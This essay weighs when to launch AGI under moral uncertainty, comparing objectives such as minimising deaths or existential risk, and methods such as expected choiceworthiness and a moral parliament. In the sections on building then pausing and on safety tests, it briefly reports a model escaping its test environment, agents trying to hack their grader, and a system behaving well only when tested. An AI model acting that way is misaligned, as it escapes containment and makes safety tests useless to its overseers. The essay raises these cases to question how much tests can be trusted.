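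That result makes how long an agreement lasts as important as how fast safety work moves. Bostrom lists several ways a pause could weaken later efforts. People might decide that an early pause had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help more. Countries might cheat on a treaty or accuse each other of cheating. If calls for a pause were ignored and no disaster followed, the public might dismiss the next warning. He adds that failed calls could still do some good, for example by bringing more money into safety research.

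Waiting might also change how good the future is if humanity survives. If each year of enforcement entrenched surveillance and made the future 0.1% worse, this would have the same effect as doubling the background hazard. Someone maximising the value of the future would then wait 31 years instead of 38, even if an AI civilisation were worth nothing. If each year instead made the future 0.1% better, for example because governments used the time to agree on how to share power, the improvement would cancel the hazard. It would then be best to keep waiting as long as the improvement and the safety progress continued.

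Finally, a failed launch might not kill everyone. Bostrom notes that someone who maximises life-years could then accept launching even an AI that was certain to be misaligned, if enough people survived and lived long enough. Suppose that a failed launch killed half of humanity, as Greenblatt guesses, and that the survivors received the same medicine as after a successful launch. At a death rate of 0.75%, the wait that minimises deaths would fall from 19 years to about 13. The wait that minimises existential risk would still be 38 years if the survivors could never regain control.

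## Choosing when unsure which objective is right

In the common example, the best wait ranges from nine to 38 years, depending on the objective. Someone can accept every probability in it and still not know when to launch, because they are unsure which objective is right. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, call this moral uncertainty. They imagine a government that knows exactly how a carbon tax would harm people alive today and help future people, but does not know how to weigh one group against the other.

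The simplest response is to act on the moral theory one finds most credible and ignore the rest. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 28% chance that maximising life-years is right. She gives 24% to each of three views about the far future, which differ over how good an AI civilisation would be. Launching AGI after nine years would maximise life-years, while the best launch times under the other views are 31, 38 and 44 years. If she acts only on the theory she finds most credible, she will launch after nine years despite being 72% sure that this is at least 22 years too early.

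She could instead choose the option most likely to be right, but that ignores how much is at stake. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork, clams and lentils for dinner. Kira thinks the clams are the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%. But if she is wrong about clams, animals suffer for her meal, whereas if she chooses lentils by mistake, she loses only a little pleasure.

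### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and his co-authors want the choice to reflect how much is at stake under each theory. They define an option's choiceworthiness as the strength of the reasons for choosing it. Their default rule is to multiply an option's choiceworthiness under each theory by one's credence in that theory (how likely one thinks it is to be true), add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total.

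Adding up the results requires a common scale. *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) suggests one for a person unsure whether to count only people now alive or everyone. Both theories value a longer or healthier life for someone now alive, so the scale can give that benefit the same value in both.

Suppose that waiting a year before launching AGI cuts the risk of extinction by half a percentage point, after allowing for background dangers. In expectation, the wait saves 41 million people now alive, but 62 million people die during it. If 10¹⁶ future lives also count, the wait saves 50 trillion of those in expectation.

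| Option | Only people now alive count (credence 99%) | Future lives count equally (credence 1%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait a year | −21 million lives | +50 trillion lives | +500 billion lives |

Under this rule, someone who is 99% sure that waiting is a mistake should still wait, because waiting is better as long as their credence in counting future lives is above about one in 2.4 million. In the common example, a person with 99% credence in minimising deaths and 1% in counting future lives would launch less than two days before the 38-year date that minimises existential risk.

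Greaves and Ord show that this happens in many decisions about population. As the number of possible lives grows, the rule increasingly favours the theory that adds up everyone's well-being, even if the decision-maker has very low credence in that theory. One of their cases is a risky act that benefits people now alive but makes extinction more likely, much like an early AGI launch. They have "some sympathy" with readers who take the result as a reason to reject the rule.

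The main objection is that the rule is fanatical, because a theory that one thinks is almost certainly false can determine every choice. This resembles the objection from tiny probabilities, but here the small probability is one's credence in a moral theory. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate it with Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% sure that he should lie, but gives 1% credence to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. If "absolutely wrong" means infinitely wrong, the rule forbids Doug to lie. Similarly, the rule would forbid every AGI launch if one gave slight credence to an absolute ban on endangering people without their consent.

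Doug should also give some credence to a theory on which letting people die is infinitely wrong, and the rule then gives no answer. MacAskill and colleagues reply that ordinary expected value has the same problem when there is a small chance of an infinitely good heaven, so whatever solves the problem there will probably solve it here. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) likewise treats fanaticism as a problem that the rule inherits from expected value.

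MacAskill and colleagues also suggest that absolutist theories might only rank options, without measuring how much worse one is than another. People could then score each option by its place in the ranking, which keeps infinities out of the sum. This is a good answer for Doug, but it does not help with the 50 trillion future lives, because that number is finite and the theory behind it does measure how much better one option is than another.

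The choice of scale also matters. Some philosophers deny that different moral theories share a scale at all. One response, which Newberry and Ord discuss, is to make the gap between the best and worst options the same size in every theory. Suppose someone divides their credence equally between minimising deaths and minimising existential risk, and can launch at any time in the next 38 years. With the gaps equalised, the best wait in the common example is about 23 and a half years. With Greaves and Ord's scale it would be almost exactly 38, even though the risks and the credence in each theory are the same.

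If we equalise the gaps, adding "never launch" to the options moves the best date back by most of a year, even though neither objective favours never launching.

### A moral parliament

Another approach, which Bostrom suggested and developed with Ord, is to imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and one does what they decide. Newberry and Ord prefer proportional chances voting, in which an option with 40% of the votes has a 40% chance of winning, so a majority cannot simply ignore everyone else.

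Suppose 60 delegates want to minimise deaths and 40 want to minimise existential risk. If they vote without a deal, there is a 60% chance of a launch after 19 years and a 40% chance of a launch after 38. Both groups would do better to agree on 25 years:

| Outcome | Share of people who survive the wait and launch | Humanity's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Vote without a deal | 78% | 93.1% |
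| Agreed launch after 25 years | 80% | 94.0% |

The middle column uses the same constant 0.75% death rate as the 19-year date, so it leaves out the effect of ageing. On these figures, both groups would prefer any date between about 23 and 29 years to an open vote. Maximising expected choiceworthiness on Greaves and Ord's scale would instead give the 40 delegates almost everything they want.

The parliament's main weakness is that its decision depends on rules nobody has settled. If the option with the most votes always won, the 60 delegates could impose their 19-year date without bargaining. Newberry and Ord accept that they describe a family of methods, and that every voting system has at least one important theoretical defect.

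Proportional chances voting has an especially serious defect here, because someone with a 1% credence in a theory that favours extinction would have to give that theory a 1% chance of winning, unless the other delegates could trade concessions for its delegate's vote. One remedy is to have the delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, then adopt whichever option gets the most votes. But delegates who knew the real rule would bargain differently.

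Donors can avoid voting altogether. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss dividing donations between causes in proportion to the donor's credence in the theories that recommend them, and note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. A donor could divide a budget between AI safety and medical research, but the launch of AGI can't be divided between two years.

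Delegates can also propose new options. The best candidates are policies that make AGI safer without leading to many deaths, since these give both groups much of what they want.

### Building AGI, then pausing

Following Bostrom's advice to build AGI quickly and then pause before launch could make the objectives agree much more closely, if safety work speeds up once the system exists. The table shows the best launch dates, in years from now, if the risk starts at 50% and developers build AGI in five years.

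| How fast the risk falls | Most life-years | Fewest deaths | Lowest existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year throughout | 9 | 19 | 38 |
| 10% a year until AGI exists, then by half each year | 8 | 10 | 13 |
| The same, but back to 10% a year after two fast years | 7 | 8 | 27 |

If fast progress continues, the dates are only five years apart instead of 29. If it stops after two years, people who count deaths or life-years want to launch soon afterwards, while those who minimise existential risk want to wait about 20 more years. Bostrom expects the fastest progress to be brief, so the last row is probably more realistic.

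People who want to minimise existential risk can also object to building the system so soon, because AI can do harm before anyone launches it. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment. A strict consent requirement could forbid building the system for the same reason.

The pause also has to last long enough. Bostrom thinks a pause by the leading company is relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator, but he puts the current lead at only a few months, and every pause in the table lasts at least two years. He suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI data centres were idle.

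### Letting safety tests set the date

People who disagree about when to launch AGI may still agree to launch it once tests show that it is safe enough. This is easier to accept than a fixed date, because pessimists expect the tests to delay the launch and optimists expect them to allow it. Bostrom thinks that a law permitting AGI once it meets safety standards might be better in theory than a ban, but that legislators would struggle to define the standards precisely.

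They would also have to choose a threshold. In the common example, the acceptable risk is 19% for maximising life-years, 6.6% for minimising deaths and 0.9% for minimising existential risk. Suppose that, as in Bostrom's model, a system with a 10% risk of catastrophe has a 10% chance of failing each test. If the risk were above the threshold, the system would have less than a 5% chance of passing

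- 15 tests in a row, for a threshold of 19%
- 44 tests in a row, for a threshold of 6.6%
- 332 tests in a row, for a threshold of 0.9%.

The cautious standard therefore requires over 20 times as much evidence as the lenient one. Gathering that evidence takes time, and those who want to save people alive today would object to the delay.

The calculation also assumes that each test is independent and that the AI system cannot cheat. The OpenAI agents that tried to hack their grader in 2026 are a reason to doubt the second assumption. A system that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass all 332. These tests also would not satisfy someone who wants the best possible future, because a system can be safe to launch and still help a dictator stay in power.

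### Using narrower AI for medicine

If medicine without AGI kept more people alive, fewer would die while waiting for AGI. If narrower AI systems built for medical research halved the death rate in the common example, from 0.75% to 0.375% a year, the wait that minimises deaths would rise from 19 years to 25. The share of people who die during that wait would still fall from 13% to 9%, and the launch risk at the end would fall from 6.6% to 3.4%. Someone who minimises existential risk would still wait 38 years, so the gap between the two dates would shrink from 19 years to about 12.

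The effect is much larger in Bostrom's case of a 90% slowdown in ageing, where a 50-year wait carries the same risk of death as a wait of less than ten years does today. People can accept a longer wait even before the treatment is ready, once they are confident that it is coming.

He also tests a more extreme case, in which the death rate drops to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI exists but before anyone launches it. The best pause gets only moderately longer, because most of the safety gains come early and his 3% discount rate makes people impatient to enjoy life after AGI even when they are unlikely to die first. With a discount rate of 1.5%, the best pause is considerably longer, especially if the system is still dangerous after the early gains. Even if nobody died while waiting, launching could eventually be worthwhile for people who were impatient and expected AGI to make life much better.

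Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the world. He thinks the death rate is more likely to rise suddenly around that time than to fall suddenly, for example if AI helps people make biological weapons. If the death rate doubled, the best pause would be somewhat shorter.

Someone who minimises existential risk therefore has a reason to object to some medical AI, because a system that can design a treatment for a virus may also help someone design the virus. If such systems doubled the background existential hazard to 0.2% a year, the wait that minimises existential risk would fall from 38 years to 31, and humanity's best chance of survival would also fall. Tools for reading scans or running trials are much easier to support than tools for designing viruses.

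Medical AI also offers little to people who will die before it arrives, or to those who hope for 1,400 years of life that only AGI can provide. It reduces the conflict most for people who simply want fewer deaths.

### What ordinary people would pay for

A policy also needs support from people who have never thought about which objective is right. *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) is a written debate on whether to prioritise preventing extinction or improving the future if humanity survives. One participant suggested that more people will support preventing extinction, which makes progress easier but also leaves work on the long-term future more neglected.

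MacAskill agreed, and used an official figure to show how much people already care about survival. To decide which safety measures are worth their cost, the US government values preventing one death at around $10 million. On that basis, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills all of them by 0.1 percentage points. With about 340 million Americans, the sum is

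340 million × 0.001 × $10 million = $3.4 trillion.

He did not expect anyone to spend that much, but thought people would demand more safety as the dangers became clearer. He saw very little public interest in questions like how to use resources outside the solar system. He still concluded that extra work on the long-term future is likely to be worth more, because so few people do it. He had once wrongly thought that work on AI takeover was hopeless too.

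Two participants doubted the $10 million figure. Christopher Clay pointed out that governments spend far more per life on air safety than on preventing disease. Tremlett thought officials had designed the figure for comparing small projects, so it could not show the value of avoiding extinction. They are right that it does not measure what people would pay, but it is better evidence of what consistency requires. A government that uses the figure for road safety needs a reason not to use it for AI.

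David Moss questioned whether preventing extinction is always more popular than shaping the long-term future. He said "promoting democracy" might attract more support than "reducing risk from AI", even if extinction sounds more urgent in the abstract, though his team's early research did not suggest this. Tyler John, more cynically, described efforts to shape the long-term future as roughly long-term power grabs by people with particular values. If others agree, these efforts will be hard to include in any compromise.

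In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, without any appeal to the far future. They argue that a democracy should not rely on such appeals, because those appeals would justify reducing existential risk even if it placed extreme burdens on people now alive. They also claim that a government that followed cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave priority to future generations.

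Cost-benefit analysis supports delay less strongly than spending, because it also counts the people who die during a delay. About three million Americans die each year. If AGI could have saved them all, a year's delay costs $30 trillion, valuing each life at $10 million. To be worthwhile, the delay must cut the risk of extinction by about 0.9 percentage points, which is close to the break-even reduction when the objective is to minimise deaths worldwide.

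Even so, the common example supports Shulman and Thornley's last claim. Launching today gives humanity a 50% chance of survival. Waiting 19 years, which minimises deaths, raises that chance to 92%, and waiting the full 38 years raises it only to 95.4%. A government that aimed only to minimise deaths would achieve more than nine-tenths of the possible improvement in humanity's chance of survival.
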